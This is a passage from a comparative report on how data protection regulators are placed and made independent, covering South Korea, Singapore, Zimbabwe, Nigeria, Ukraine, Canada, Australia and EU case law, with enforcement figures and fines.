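The regulator's form did not change after 2022, so it cannot explain the further rise. The National Assembly amended the act in March 2023, and from that September the 3% applied to a company's total sales, minus any sales it could show were unrelated to the violation. Companies and public bodies also reported more leaks, with 318 in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and hacking caused most of the increase.

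The Coupang case reflects these changes. In June 2026 the PIPC fined Coupang, Korea's biggest online retailer, 423.6 billion won for a breach that exposed the data of about 37.5 million people, and another 201.1 billion for collecting records of online activity without permission and other violations, according to Prokerala's *Coupang fined record $410 million over huge data breach, unauthorised data collection* (2026). The second fine resembles the one in the Google case but is almost three times as large. The PIPC decided both cases, so the difference must come from the law, the companies' sales or the facts. One outside estimate put the maximum total fine above 1 trillion won, according to 吳's *Coupang挨罰6246億韓元 南韓史上最大個資裁罰震撼科技業* (2026).

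The ceiling on fines has since gone up again. From 11 September 2026, the PIPC can fine a company up to 10% of its total sales for a large leak that the company caused deliberately or through gross negligence. The enforcement record after that date will be even weaker evidence about the effect of the regulator's form.

### Fines in court

The Supreme Court of Korea rejected one fine imposed under the old arrangement. In November 2018 the online retailer WeMakePrice misconfigured the cache, the temporary store that speeds up loading, on a page for a one-day sale, and 29 shoppers saw the personal details of 20 others. The company reported the error the next day. In December 2019 the telecom regulator fined it 1.852 billion won, or nearly 93 million won for each person exposed. The PIPC inherited the case and lost it in October 2023, in the Supreme Court's *2022두68923 시정명령 등 처분 취소청구의 소* (2023).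 The judges found the fine out of proportion to one employee's mistake that lasted one day. They noted that the PIPC's own guidelines, revised in October 2022, would have allowed it to waive a fine for a careless error affecting fewer than 100 people.

The PIPC did win the argument about how to calculate fines. A lower court had counted only sales from the one-day event as "related". The Supreme Court counted the whole shopping site's sales, because the leaked data came from the site's main customer database. On that reading, the old rule already covered all the sales of a service whose main database leaked. The size of the companies and their breaches may therefore explain more of the SK Telecom and Coupang fines, and the 2023 amendment less, than the change in wording suggests.

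The PIPC's largest early fines have held up in court so far. Google and Meta sued over them in February 2023, and the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed both cases in January 2025.

The Coupang fine is the harder test. The company has said it will go to court, and Lee (2026), in *Coupang pledges legal action against record $409 mil. fine*, reported that a backlash was likely from the United States, where Coupang has its headquarters. Under the WeMakePrice ruling, courts must weigh how many people a leak affected, which favours the PIPC, and compare the fine with those in similar cases, which favours Coupang because its fine is more than four times the previous record. The PIPC has asked to double its litigation budget to 1.6 billion won for 2027, about a quarter of one percent of the Coupang fine.

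### How far the PIPC stands from the government

The commissioners are well protected on paper, since the government can remove them only for long-term incapacity, breaking the law or becoming disqualified from office. The President appoints the chair and vice chair on the prime minister's recommendation, and two more members on the chair's. The National Assembly recommends the other five, two through the President's party and three through the other parties. The President's side therefore has a hand in choosing six of the nine. Commissioners serve three-year terms, renewable once. The terms are a year shorter than the minimum the GDPR sets for European authorities, and a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason not to displease the people who decide on it.

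In *Opinion 32/2021 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2021), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, accepted that the procedure for appointing members of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) met the standard. However, it asked the European Commission to watch for anything that might affect the members' independence. It also noted that the draft decision gave no figures for the PIPC's funding or staff, and the European Commission added them to the final text.

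The Korean government's answer dealt mainly with the prime minister, who can suspend or revoke an agency's unlawful or unjust acts under a general law, with the President's approval. That power does not cover the PIPC's investigations and sanctions, and the government told the EU that no prime minister had used it against any agency since the rule was introduced in 1963. The European Commission concluded that the PIPC acts with "complete independence".

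Joo and colleagues are more concerned with the PIPC's daily dependence on ministries. The PIPC delegates some of its work, including inspections, to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which belongs to the science ministry. Although it has formal authority over personnel, it also needs approval from the interior and finance ministries to take on more specialists. They see this approval requirement as a main reason it could not hire investigators as public-sector leaks increased.

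The PIPC's sanctions against public bodies are better evidence of how freely it acts. The first came in January 2021, against local governments that inspectors had visited before the reform took effect, so they partly reflect work done under the old system. In 2025 public bodies received 77 of the 227 sanctions, and 22 of those went to central government and constitutional agencies. In May 2026 the PIPC fined the interior ministry 273 million won after coding errors on the government's online services portal exposed the records of 1,233 people, according to Asia Economy's *Government24 Personal Data Leak Caused by Negligence*. That ministry enforced the law until 2020, and the PIPC still needs its consent to hire.

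## Singapore, Zimbabwe and Nigeria: data protection inside telecom and IT agencies

South Korea took data protection away from its telecom regulator in 2020. Singapore, by contrast, started its data protection commission in 2013 as an offshoot of its telecom regulator and merged it into a larger regulator in 2016. Zimbabwe gave the job to its telecom regulator in 2021. Nigeria first assigned data protection to its information technology development agency, then created a separate commission under a 2023 act.

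Telecom regulators are a convenient place to put data protection, partly because they regularly take on new fields. According to the Digital Regulation Platform's *Regulator structure and mandate* (2020), a guide for telecom officials, "converged" regulators, which cover telecoms, broadcasting and related services together, rose from about a third of the world's total in 2007 to more than 70% by 2017. But some telecom regulators must also help their industry grow, which gives them a reason to go easy on firms that profit from personal data.

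### Singapore's commission of telecom officials

Singapore's parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in October 2012. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) opened in January 2013 with the support of the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), the telecom regulator. All six commissioners were IDA officials, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Commission and Advisory Committee to Administer and Advise on Personal Data Protection* (2012). The chairman was IDA's deputy chief executive and its director-general of telecoms and post. Another member enforced competition rules on phone companies. Only one had data protection in his job title, and he also ran strategy for the government's computer systems.

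Outsiders sat on a separate advisory committee of eight, which included a law dean, the head of the Singapore Business Federation and the president of the consumers' association.

The PDPC started slowly, though it could borrow its host's staff. Its main rules took effect in July 2014, after an 18-month transition for businesses, and it published its first decisions in April 2016, more than three years after it opened. California's privacy agency, which had no host, took not much longer to reach its first penalty. By the end of September 2016, the PDPC had found key lapses at 18 organisations, according to its *Annual Report 2015/16*.

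In October 2016 the government merged IDA with the media regulator to form the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA), and put the PDPC inside it. The data protection act now designates IMDA as the commission, as the extracts in Legal Wires' *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* show. The PDPC has its own commissioner and investigators, but it is legally the same body as IMDA. Its chairman welcomed the move because it would keep data protection rules and the government's data policies "in sync".

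### Who appoints, who pays and who decides

The minister appoints every member of IMDA, according to the sections of its founding act that Legal Wires quotes. The minister can also give IMDA directions under a general law on public bodies. IMDA chooses the data protection commissioner from among its own employees and other public officers, so an outsider, such as a law professor or a consumer advocate, would have to join the public service before leading the commission.

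IMDA also pays for data protection. Its funds include the money it receives for its purposes and the fees it collects under the acts it administers. The law lets it spend these funds on any of its functions, so, as with the hypothetical Country A, it is hard to tell from IMDA's total budget how much goes to data protection.

The law does put one barrier between IMDA, as host, and individual cases. When IMDA delegates a power to the commissioner, it must publish notice of the delegation, the commissioner must use the power in their own name, and IMDA may not use it while the delegation lasts. On paper, this means IMDA's board cannot simply overrule the commissioner on a fine. Data protection appeals also go to a separate Data Protection Appeal Panel, whereas companies that object to IMDA's media competition decisions appeal to the minister.

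In practice the commissioner is one of IMDA's senior managers. PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026) announced that Denise Wong would take over on 1 April 2026 and keep her post as an assistant chief executive of IMDA. As commissioner she oversees all enforcement decisions. As assistant chief executive she oversees policy on data and AI governance and the development of the businesses and institutions that work with data and AI. The barrier that keeps the rest of IMDA out of a case cannot separate her two roles.

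### An exemption for the government

A regulator needs independence most when it has to judge the government that appointed it, which Singapore's commission rarely has to do. Section 4 of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) exempts all public agencies from the act's main duties, including ministries, departments, tribunals and any statutory body that the minister adds to the list by notice. Where another statute conflicts with the main duties, the other statute prevails.

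Government offices follow their own rules, set out in Smart Nation Singapore's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2021). Which rules apply depends on a body's legal status, so the commission could fine SingHealth, which runs public hospitals, after hackers took the records of 1.5 million patients in 2018, but it could not have fined a ministry.

Most authorities in the Global Privacy Assembly's census also supervise public bodies, but Singapore's commission could not have imposed most of the sanctions South Korea imposed on public bodies. The commission's independence in practice is hard to judge because the cases that would best test it do not arise.

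### Promoting an industry and policing it

Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* lists IMDA's functions, the first of which is to help the information, communications and media industry grow and compete at home and abroad. Regulating telecoms and media comes further down the list. The government has been open about combining the two roles. When it announced the merger, the minister, Yaacob Ibrahim, called the new body a "converged promoter and regulator" that would foster "pro-enterprise regulations", according to Digital News Asia's *Singapore forms two new IT bodies, IDA and MDA merged*. Nearly a decade later, the *Public Consultation on the Draft Info-Communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill* (2025) from MDDI, the ministry responsible, still described IMDA as the "single regulator and developer" of telecoms and media.

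The same mix exists lower down in IMDA. *Data Innovation & Protection* lists AI and data innovation, ecosystem development, and the PDPC as responsibilities of one IMDA group. If a proposed rule would protect customers but make a data business less profitable, officials with opposite aims can settle it inside that group. Two separate agencies would have to argue it out before ministers or in public, and outsiders would at least know they had disagreed.

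Singapore treats data protection and economic growth as aims that support each other. The commission's stated mission is to promote and enforce data protection, and so build trust between businesses and consumers and help the economy. The act balances people's right to protect their data against organisations' need to use it.

That answer is convincing for data breaches. Companies don't depend on weak security for their profits, so an industry regulator can punish carelessness without hurting the industry. It is less convincing where the profitable practice is the problem, as with the targeted advertising for which South Korea fined Google and Meta. Most of the commission's recent enforcement concerns data breaches. In PDPC's *Singapore’s Data Breach Landscape 2023/24* (2025), cyber incidents accounted for 82% of the cases in which it acted against companies with weak security.

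In 2026 the commission consulted on guidelines for organisations that train generative AI models on personal data (Lee, 2026, *Singapore proposes mandatory notification when firms use personal data for AI training*). Under the proposed guidelines, a company could no longer rely on a privacy notice that mentions "new product development". It would need a specific notice, such as a pop-up, explaining what the model does, which data it takes in and how to opt out. A firm building a text-to-speech feature, for example, would have to tell users that it was training the model on their voice recordings.

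The guidelines are among Wong's priorities, and she is also responsible for developing the AI ecosystem. They would make companies more open while leaving them free to train on the data of anyone who does not object. A regulator with no duty to the industry might have proposed the same thing. The commission's response once a large company ignores the guidelines will be better evidence of how the twin roles affect its decisions.

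### What the fines amount to

Before October 2022 the commission could fine an organisation up to S$1 million. The limit is now S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The commission imposed its largest fine, S$750,000, under the old limit, on Integrated Health Information Systems, the technology supplier in the SingHealth case. It fined SingHealth itself S$250,000. *Marina Bay Sands fined $315,000 over 2023 data breach* (Koh, 2025) reports that the casino and hotel resort's fine was the second largest.

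| Organisation | Breach | People affected | Fine (S$) | Fine per person (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingHealth and its supplier | June 2018 | 1.5 million | 1,000,000 | 0.67 |
| Courts (retailer) | September 2022 | 946,972 | 178,000 | 0.19 |
| Rajah & Tann (law firm) | July 2023 | over 100,000 | 247,000 | under 2.47 |
| Marina Bay Sands | October 2023 | 665,495 | 315,000 | 0.47 |

South Korea's fine on Coupang for its data breach came to about US$7 per person. The Singapore cases were not especially mild. Marina Bay Sands had relied on one employee to list the settings to carry over to new software, and for six months nobody noticed that one was missing. At Rajah & Tann, the cybersecurity manager dismissed warnings that an outside security company had sent on three consecutive days, according to Hamzah (2026), in *Top law firm Rajah & Tann fined S$247,000 for data breach*. The firm's S$247,000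 fine had originally been S$317,000. The Courts case was the company's third violation since January 2019, according to Lee (2026), in *Courts fined $178,000 for massive data leak*.

The cases were also slow. In November 2026 Courts paid a penalty over an attack in September 2022, and the law firm's case took more than three years.

Marina Bay Sands is the best test of the new ceiling, because the breach happened a year after the change. The resort earned S$965 million in the third quarter of 2025. Its annual turnover must be higher than that, so the commission could probably have fined it more than S$96 million. The actual fine was about a third of one percent of that amount. The commission said it considered the number of people affected, the company's admission of liability and its quick repairs.

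The comparison with South Korea makes it harder to attribute Singapore's low fines to the host agency. Korea's commission also promotes the use of data, yet it fined SK Telecom close to US$90 million when its ceiling was 3% of sales, so a duty to encourage data use does not by itself keep fines low. Unlike IMDA, however, Korea's commission does not have to make the telecom and technology industry more competitive. That difference may matter, and so may the instruction in Singapore's law to balance the needs of companies against the rights of individuals. The published cases are not enough to separate the effects of the two.

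The number of cases is also uncertain. The commission reported that its enforcement actions, which include fines, directions and companies' voluntary undertakings, rose by 200% within a year in 2023–24. It gave no totals, so the increase could be 10 cases or 200. An unofficial archive hosted by Choco Up holds about 240 published decisions, the newest from December 2023. If that is close to the true number, the commission published about 30 a year from 2016. Many of the fines are small. In January 2026 it fined one company S$17,500, according to PDPC's *Breach of the Protection Obligation by Singapore Data Hub Pte Ltd* (2026).

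### Zimbabwe's two acts

Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act of 2021 gave the job of data protection regulator to the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ), which another act had set up to regulate phone and postal services. A POTRAZ official said that the arrangement might one day lead to a separate authority, but that creating one at the outset would have cost more and taken longer. The interview appears in *Continuing and Emerging Issues for Data Protection Authorities*, a study of seven countries in southern Africa by the press freedom group MISA Zimbabwe.

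The data protection act forbids any person or authority to direct or control POTRAZ in its work under the act, but the telecom act still governs how POTRAZ is made up and run. The telecom act gives the minister and the President significant influence over who sits on the board. The minister may also give the board policy directions considered "necessary in the national interest" and, after consulting the President, may tell it to reverse, suspend or rescind a decision.

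If a minister ordered POTRAZ to withdraw a data protection decision, POTRAZ could cite the data protection act, the minister could cite the telecom act, and a court would have to choose between them. The ban on ministerial direction over data protection does little, however, because the same board must take direction on telecom. Its members know that the minister can overturn their telecom decisions and has a say in whether they keep their seats, so the minister may never need to give an order on data protection.

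The data protection act also leaves gaps. POTRAZ must take administrative acts that break the data protection law to court "in consultation with" the information minister. Under Zimbabwe's constitution, an official who must act "after consultation" is free to ignore the advice. MISA Zimbabwe infers that "in consultation with" means the opposite, so POTRAZ would need the minister's agreement before challenging another part of the government. It admits that this reading may be wrong. Another clause allows directions on sensitive information that affects national security or the interests of the state.

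The act's stated aim is to increase cybersecurity so that people and organisations will trust digital technology, a purpose that also suits a telecom regulator better than a privacy regulator. MISA Zimbabwe adds that the act does not say whether POTRAZ must report on this work to parliament.

### Do separate authorities take longer?

POTRAZ's argument about speed can be checked against other African countries. Babalola and Sesan (2021), in *Data Protection Authorities in Africa*, give dates for several that chose a separate authority:

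| Country | Law passed | Authority established |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | 2001 | 2015 |
| Burkina Faso | 2004 | 2007 |
| Tunisia | 2004 | 2008 |
| Senegal | 2008 | 2008 |
| Morocco | 2009 | 2009 |
| Angola | 2011 | 2016, with members in office from 2019 |
| Algeria | 2018 | not by mid-2021 |

Cape Verde waited 14 years for its data protection authority, and Algeria's law could not come into force until its authority existed. Adding data protection to an existing regulator avoids that kind of delay, because the regulator already has an office and a board when the law passes. But Senegal and Morocco set up separate authorities in the same year as their laws, so the long delays are at least partly a matter of political will. A government that is slow to appoint commissioners may also be slow to fund a telecom regulator's data protection work.

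### Other hosts, and separate bodies that depend on ministers

MISA Zimbabwe names Eswatini, Rwanda, Chad and Ivory Coast as countries with similar arrangements. Chad's host is an agency for computer security and electronic certification, and Ivory Coast's is the telecom regulator. The origins of the laws may partly explain the choice of host. The EU and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency, supported a programme to harmonise rules for the information and communications market, and many southern African countries drew on a model law written under it. Telecom ministries and regulators were the model law's natural audience.

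Eswatini's 2022 act made its communications commission the data protection authority. The commission's founding law protects it from outside direction, but the telecom minister appoints its members. It also coordinates cybersecurity, enforces security standards for critical infrastructure and acts as secretariat to the national cybersecurity council. Its data protection mandate extends to information privacy under "any other law", which could draw it into banking or consumer disputes. Unlike POTRAZ, it must report to parliament.

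Creating a separate authority does not free data protection from ministers' influence. In Botswana the minister appoints the data protection commissioner and the deputy, and may give the commission directions "of a general or a specific nature", which it must record and carry out. In Lesotho the prime minister chooses the commissioners on the minister's advice, after public nominations. In Angola the President, the National Assembly and the judiciary each propose board members, but the President can dissolve the board if it fails in its mission.

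South Africa's Information Regulator is probably the closest to an independent authority in the region. Yet it gets its funding through the justice ministry, which handles a great deal of personal data the regulator is supposed to supervise. South African members of parliament have called on the regulator to stop using the ministry's policies and procedures, since the regulator answers directly to parliament.

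By that standard, a telecom host with its own licence income could depend less on ministers for money than a separate authority funded by a ministry grant. But a minister's power over the host's board can offset that independence.

### What the African studies could count

Babalola, a Nigerian lawyer, and Sesan, head of the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, described the data protection laws and authorities of 30 African countries, using only information they could verify and easily obtain. They left out Zimbabwe and Rwanda, which had only bills at the time. For each country they recorded how commissioners get and lose their posts, who sets the authority's budget, and what investigations and sanctions it had disclosed.

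Babalola and Sesan found very little on sanctions. Most authorities had told the public almost nothing about their cases, while the British regulator publishes its decisions on its website. They concluded that, with very few exceptions, people see African authorities as subdued by those who appoint them or held back by poor infrastructure. This conclusion is about perception, and an authority that publishes nothing may be idle or may be working quietly, which can't be determined from published cases.

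Around 2023, MISA Zimbabwe combined a desk review of seven countries' laws with interviews. It found that the executive, through a minister, sets the budgets of most of these authorities, and that ministers or prime ministers are involved in appointments in almost all the countries. But it also argued that independence gets too much attention, because authorities also lack money, technical skill and the means to enforce their decisions, and even an independent authority protects no one if it cannot investigate automated decisions or transfers of data abroad.

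These findings agree with Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's but are not independent confirmation, because MISA Zimbabwe drew on both earlier studies. The two African studies also come from advocacy groups, though most of their claims about appointments and budgets rest on statutes that anyone can check.

The studies do not show that telecom hosts perform worse than separate authorities in Africa. Authorities of both kinds disclosed little, and ministers had influence over both. Singapore's minister has as much formal power over IMDA as many African ministers have over their authorities, yet the PDPC publishes its decisions when it finds a breach. In 2016 it said it did this to be open and to help companies understand the law. A host agency can publish its decisions if the government lets it, and choosing a telecom regulator as the host makes this neither more nor less likely.

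### Nigeria's change of regulator

When Babalola and Sesan wrote in 2021, Nigeria's data protection authority was the National Information Technology Development Agency, which worked under the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation. It had the same difficulty as IMDA, since its main task was to develop the technology sector whose data use it regulated. One Nigerian interviewed by MISA Zimbabwe said that governments sometimes pass data protection laws to score political points.

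Nigeria's 2023 act moved data protection to a separate commission. But the consumer and competition commission was the first to penalize Meta over its data practices, in 2024. The data protection commission imposed its own penalty in 2025.

In Nigeria, as in California, an office with general powers acted before the specialist did, which is unsurprising because it already had investigators and lawyers. Nigeria also shows that a government can create a specialist and still let a consumer agency pursue data cases, though companies then answer to two authorities over their handling of data.

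## Ukraine: data protection inside the human rights ombudsman's office

Ukraine placed data protection in the office of its human rights ombudsman, the Ukrainian Parliament Commissioner for Human Rights, which is outside the government. Parliament elects the ombudsman, and no minister can order the office to drop a case. In Singapore and Zimbabwe, by contrast, ministers have a say over the telecom and IT agencies that host data protection. The ombudsman hears complaints that public bodies have violated people's rights, so the office routinely investigates ministries, whereas Singapore's data protection commission has no power over them.

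This independence makes an ombudsman's office an attractive place to put a data protection regulator, but the institution developed without powers to punish. An ombudsman investigates, publishes findings and recommends a remedy, and relies on parliament and the press to embarrass officials who refuse. A phone company that mishandles its customers' data does not have to answer to parliament as a ministry does.

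### Why Ukraine closed its separate service

Ukraine first gave data protection to a separate body. After parliament passed a data protection law in 2010, the government set up a State Service for Personal Data Protection, which the cabinet directed through the justice minister. The service worked only on data protection, but it took orders from a government whose databases it was supposed to inspect. Ukraine had also ratified the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, and a protocol to that treaty requires supervisors to be completely independent. In July 2013 parliament voted to move the work to the ombudsman. The transfer took effect on 1 January 2014, and the service closed.

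Ukraine chose an office that was already independent but had little experience regulating companies. Six years later, South Korea responded to a similar European demand by strengthening a separate commission.

### A small share of a large caseload

The ombudsman's office received 152,592 appeals in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to ZMINA's *Shadow report for European Commission highlights gaps in ombudsman legislation in Ukraine* (2026). ZMINA is a Ukrainian human rights group in a coalition that writes an unofficial annual assessment to complement the EU's own. In the first half of 2026, the most common subjects of appeals included the rights of soldiers, prisoners of war and their families, the treatment of people in custody, and harm from the Russian invasion.

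Data protection accounted for 2,262 of the 2025 appeals, or about 1.5%, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026). Of these, 1,422 alleged unlawful handling of personal data and 157 concerned people's access to their own records. The other 683 asked for explanations of the law or raised organisational questions. Caseload is only a rough stand-in for staff and money, but the small share suggests that data protection has difficulty getting attention in an office with these other duties during a war.

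The office carried out 98 data protection inspections that year and issued 75 orders to correct violations. Its referrals led to 35 criminal cases. It started no administrative offence cases, which are the usual way to impose a fine. South Korea's commission closed 227 investigations with sanctions in the same year.

The ombudsman's own independence is also limited. A 2022 amendment to the martial law act lets parliament dismiss the ombudsman through a vote of no confidence, and parliament used it in May 2022 to remove Lyudmyla Denisova. The amendment was still in force in 2026, and ZMINA reports that the coalition considers it a threat to the institution. An ombudsman protected from ministers can still depend on a parliamentary majority that usually supports those ministers.

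### Why companies have little to fear

When inspectors find a violation, they can order the organisation to correct it. To seek a fine, the office must draw up a protocol, the formal record of an administrative offence, and send it to a court, which decides whether to impose a penalty.

The coalition argues that this second stage means punishment comes too long after the offence, because Ukraine's courts are overloaded. Slow courts alone cannot explain the 2025 figures, since the office sent them no protocols. Inspectors may have thought that a fine was not worth the work. Ukraine's Code of Administrative Offences caps the fine at 34,000 hryvnias, less than $1,000, and imposes it on a responsible official or sole trader instead of the company.

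The organisations may also have obeyed the 75 orders, making fines unnecessary, or the office may have preferred criminal prosecution. Yulia Derkachenko, the ombudsman's representative for information rights, told a conference in Kyiv that most of the privacy violations people report fall under the criminal code's article on collecting confidential information without consent. She also said that supervision, which includes planned and surprise inspections, was "not a natural" role for the ombudsman, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026).

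Relying on courts to impose sanctions does not by itself break European standards. The official notes to the Council of Europe's modernised treaty, Convention 108+, allow the authority to propose a sanction and a court to impose it where the legal system requires this. The American FTC also needs a court for its largest penalties, including its record one against Facebook. But the notes also require sanctions to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive (reproduced in Pirc Musar, 2022, *Comments on the Draft Law of Ukraine On the National Commission*, a legal opinion for the Council of Europe). A maximum fine of under $1,000 is not dissuasive for a large company.

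### What the Council of Europe compared

In a Council of Europe study, *Analysis of the European Models of the Independent Oversight Authority*, Šinkūnienė, Oleksiuk and Shevchuk (2021) looked for a better model for Ukraine. They sent a questionnaire to data protection authorities in the EU and its close neighbours, and 20 replied. They compared the authorities' place in the state, the range of organisations they supervised and the guarantees of their independence. They also compared the authorities' powers to investigate, correct violations, write rules, advise lawmakers and go to court, and their work in educating the public.

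Some countries, including Ireland, Estonia and Croatia, have a single commissioner, while France, Italy and Greece have a board. Iceland combines the two, with a commissioner for daily work and a board for major cases and fines. The experts accepted all three arrangements. They also accepted a role for governments in appointments, since the government takes part in 12 of the 18 countries they listed.

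The experts were stricter about money and staff. Twelve authorities received their budget directly from the state and seven through a ministry or another institution, but the experts wanted every authority to have a separate public budget either way. Ten authorities had a legal limit on staff numbers. The experts advised against such limits because an authority could have enough money and still be unable to hire. The South Korean commission had a similar complaint.

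Nearly all the authorities surveyed, eighteen of them, had their own legal personality, meaning they could act in law in their own name, and none sat inside another institution. The experts recommended that Ukraine not place its authority within any other public body. They also said any organisational overlap with another state institution would leave the authority open to suspicion of bias.

The survey is weak evidence that placing a data protection authority inside another institution works badly. EU law requires each authority to be independent, with its own staff and budget, so the researchers were unlikely to find an embedded authority in the EU, and they had no results from one to compare. Their main example of harmful overlap was Austria, where officials of the Federal Chancellery staffed the body that supervised the Chancellery. The ministries and companies that Ukraine's ombudsman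 inspects do not staff its office. The experts' case for separate staff and money is stronger, because an ombudsman can move inspectors to more urgent tasks, such as work on prisoners of war, and few outsiders would notice.

The most useful of their 37 recommendations for Ukraine's enforcement problem was to copy the powers of Estonia's inspectorate. Estonia's legal system has no GDPR-style administrative fines, so the inspectorate fines violators under the law on offences. Ukraine could do the same with or without a new commission.

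### Two bills and a missed deadline

Bill 6177, which members of parliament submitted in October 2021, would create a National Commission for Personal Data Protection and Access to Public Information. A companion bill would replace the 2010 data protection law. Parliament rejected the first version of that bill and received another, bill 8153, in October 2022, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

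Pirc Musar, who had run Slovenia's combined authority for data protection and public information, reviewed the commission bill in January 2022. Her main objection was that the cabinet would have more influence over the new commission than Convention 108+ allows. The cabinet would appoint the members after an open competition, and the commission would report to the cabinet and be under its control. The bill did not define that control, but she wrote that "any government control diminishes the independence of the Commission". She recommended that the commission report only to parliament.

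| | Ombudsman's office | Commission in the 2021 bill | Council of Europe experts' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Parliament | Cabinet, after a competition | Government, parliament or head of state |
| Who oversees it | Parliament | Parliament and cabinet | No control beyond financial audit and the courts |
| Other main duties | All human rights complaints | Public access to information | Not inside another institution |
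| Who imposes fines | Courts | The commission | An authority with powers like Estonia's |

The bill would therefore give Ukraine a regulator that could fine companies but would be somewhat less independent of ministers than the ombudsman. Parliament could avoid this by rewriting the clauses on appointment and control. Pirc Musar pointed to the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, whose law parliament amended in 2021 to keep the cabinet from interfering.

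The second problem she found was that the commission would rule on appeals against officials who refused requests for public records, and could also inspect those officials on its own initiative. She argued that the same body should not normally do both, because an appeal body weighs two sides while an inspector acts for the public interest. A data protection authority also advises organisations, and its advice about a record could prejudge a later appeal over it. Five of the authorities in the 2021 survey also had duties on access to official documents, so the combination is workable, but a separate commission would still have conflicting duties.

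Ihor Rozkladai of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian legal group, also told the Kyiv conference that data protection must not close off government records. He said the law on access to public information had made possible the investigations into former president Viktor Yanukovych's residence. He thinks either one authority or two could work, depending on a country's legal culture.

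The main argument for a commission is that Ukraine cannot meet EU membership requirements without an independent supervisor. Under the government's accession plan, the commission was to be working by the end of 2026. ZMINA reports that, at the end of October, bill 6177 had not advanced in parliament for five years. Bill 8153 passed its first reading in November 2024 and went back for revision, and lawmakers wanted amendments such as a ban on sending personal data to Russia. By June 2026 the Council of Europe had reviewed the revised text positively, but the working group that was to finish it had not yet met.

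Opponents of haste cite funding and staffing. Rozkladai expects an independent authority to be extremely hard to set up now, partly because it would need a lot of money. Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at the Digital Security Lab, worries about finding people who know both European law and how data systems work. Sharing the ombudsman's offices and managers saves money but doesn't ease the shortage of specialists, whom the ombudsman's office also needs.

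*Data Protected Ukraine*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, attributes the delay in adopting EU rules to the war. This is plausible for the first years, since the commission bill was only four months old when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Since then, however, parliament has given first readings to two related bills, bill 8153 and, in May 2026, a bill on the ombudsman's own status, but not to the commission bill.

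A commentator in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements* instead blames the digital ministry, arguing that it does not want a strong regulator because one might shut down Diia, the government's app for identity documents and public services. This is a guess about the ministry's motives, and the prediction about Diia is overstated, since Poland and other EU countries run similar apps under independent authorities. But the suspicion explains why Avdieieva insists that neither political parties nor bodies under political influence should choose the commission's members.

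### Canada and Australia: leaving the human rights commission

Canada and Australia also first placed privacy oversight inside a human rights body. Canada's human rights act of 1977 made the first privacy commissioner a member of the new Canadian Human Rights Commission. The position moved out of the commission in 1983, when a Privacy Act and an Access to Information Act took effect. Each law had its own commissioner, who reported directly to Parliament, and privacy oversight no longer had to sit in a commission mainly concerned with discrimination.

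Australia put its privacy commissioner in the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission when its Privacy Act took effect in 1989. At first the act mostly covered federal agencies. The commissioner moved to a separate office in July 2000, and in the same year parliament extended the act to much of the private sector. The separate office gave what had been a small unit its own staff and budget to supervise thousands of companies.

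Neither move gave the commissioner the power to fine. In 2019 Canada's commissioner concluded that Facebook had broken the law in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and Facebook rejected the recommendations. The commissioner sued in 2020, lost in 2023 and won on appeal in 2024, five years after the FTC settled with Facebook over the same events. Australia's commissioner has been able to ask a court for civil penalties only since 2014. The first came 25 years after the commissioner left the human rights commission, in October 2025, when the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach.

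## Ireland: an independent authority protected by EU law

EU law requires every member state to make its data protection regulator independent, and Ukraine has to do the same. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) already has this protection. It leads many of the EU's biggest cases because Meta, Google, TikTok and other large technology companies run their European business from Ireland. It has imposed more in fines than any other European authority, yet critics have long accused it of shielding the companies it regulates.

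### What "complete independence" requires

The EU's first data protection law, a 1995 directive, required DPAs to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted it in three cases that the European Commission brought against member states.

In Germany, state governments scrutinized the authorities that checked private companies' use of data. Germany argued that the authorities had to be independent only of the companies they oversaw. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice disagreed, because such scrutiny let a government influence the authorities' decisions or replace them with its own. The EDPS (2010), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, noted in its summary of the case that a government may also have a stake in the outcome.

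By law, Austria's authority was free of government instructions. But its managing member was a career official of the Federal Chancellery, its staff were Chancellery civil servants, and the Chancellor had a right to be told about all its work, according to the EDPS's *Commission v. Austria* (2012). The Court ruled that the authority was not independent. A managing member whose Chancellery superior wrote the appraisals that led to promotion might try to please the Chancellery without being asked. The Court called this "prior compliance" in a passage quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service.

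In September 2008, Hungary appointed András Jóri as data protection supervisor for six years. He carried out high-profile investigations of the government's data practices, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. Parliament then replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012, headed by Attila Péterfalvi. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014) that a country must let a supervisor serve the full term unless one of the grounds for removal already in its law applies, such as a criminal conviction. By then Jóri's original term had less than six months left, and Péterfalvi kept the job.

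In each of these cases, the Court treated the risk of influence as enough, without finding that a government had changed a particular decision. A judge can easily apply this standard by reading the statute, but the rulings therefore cover only formal independence and leave others to assess whether an authority is independent in practice.

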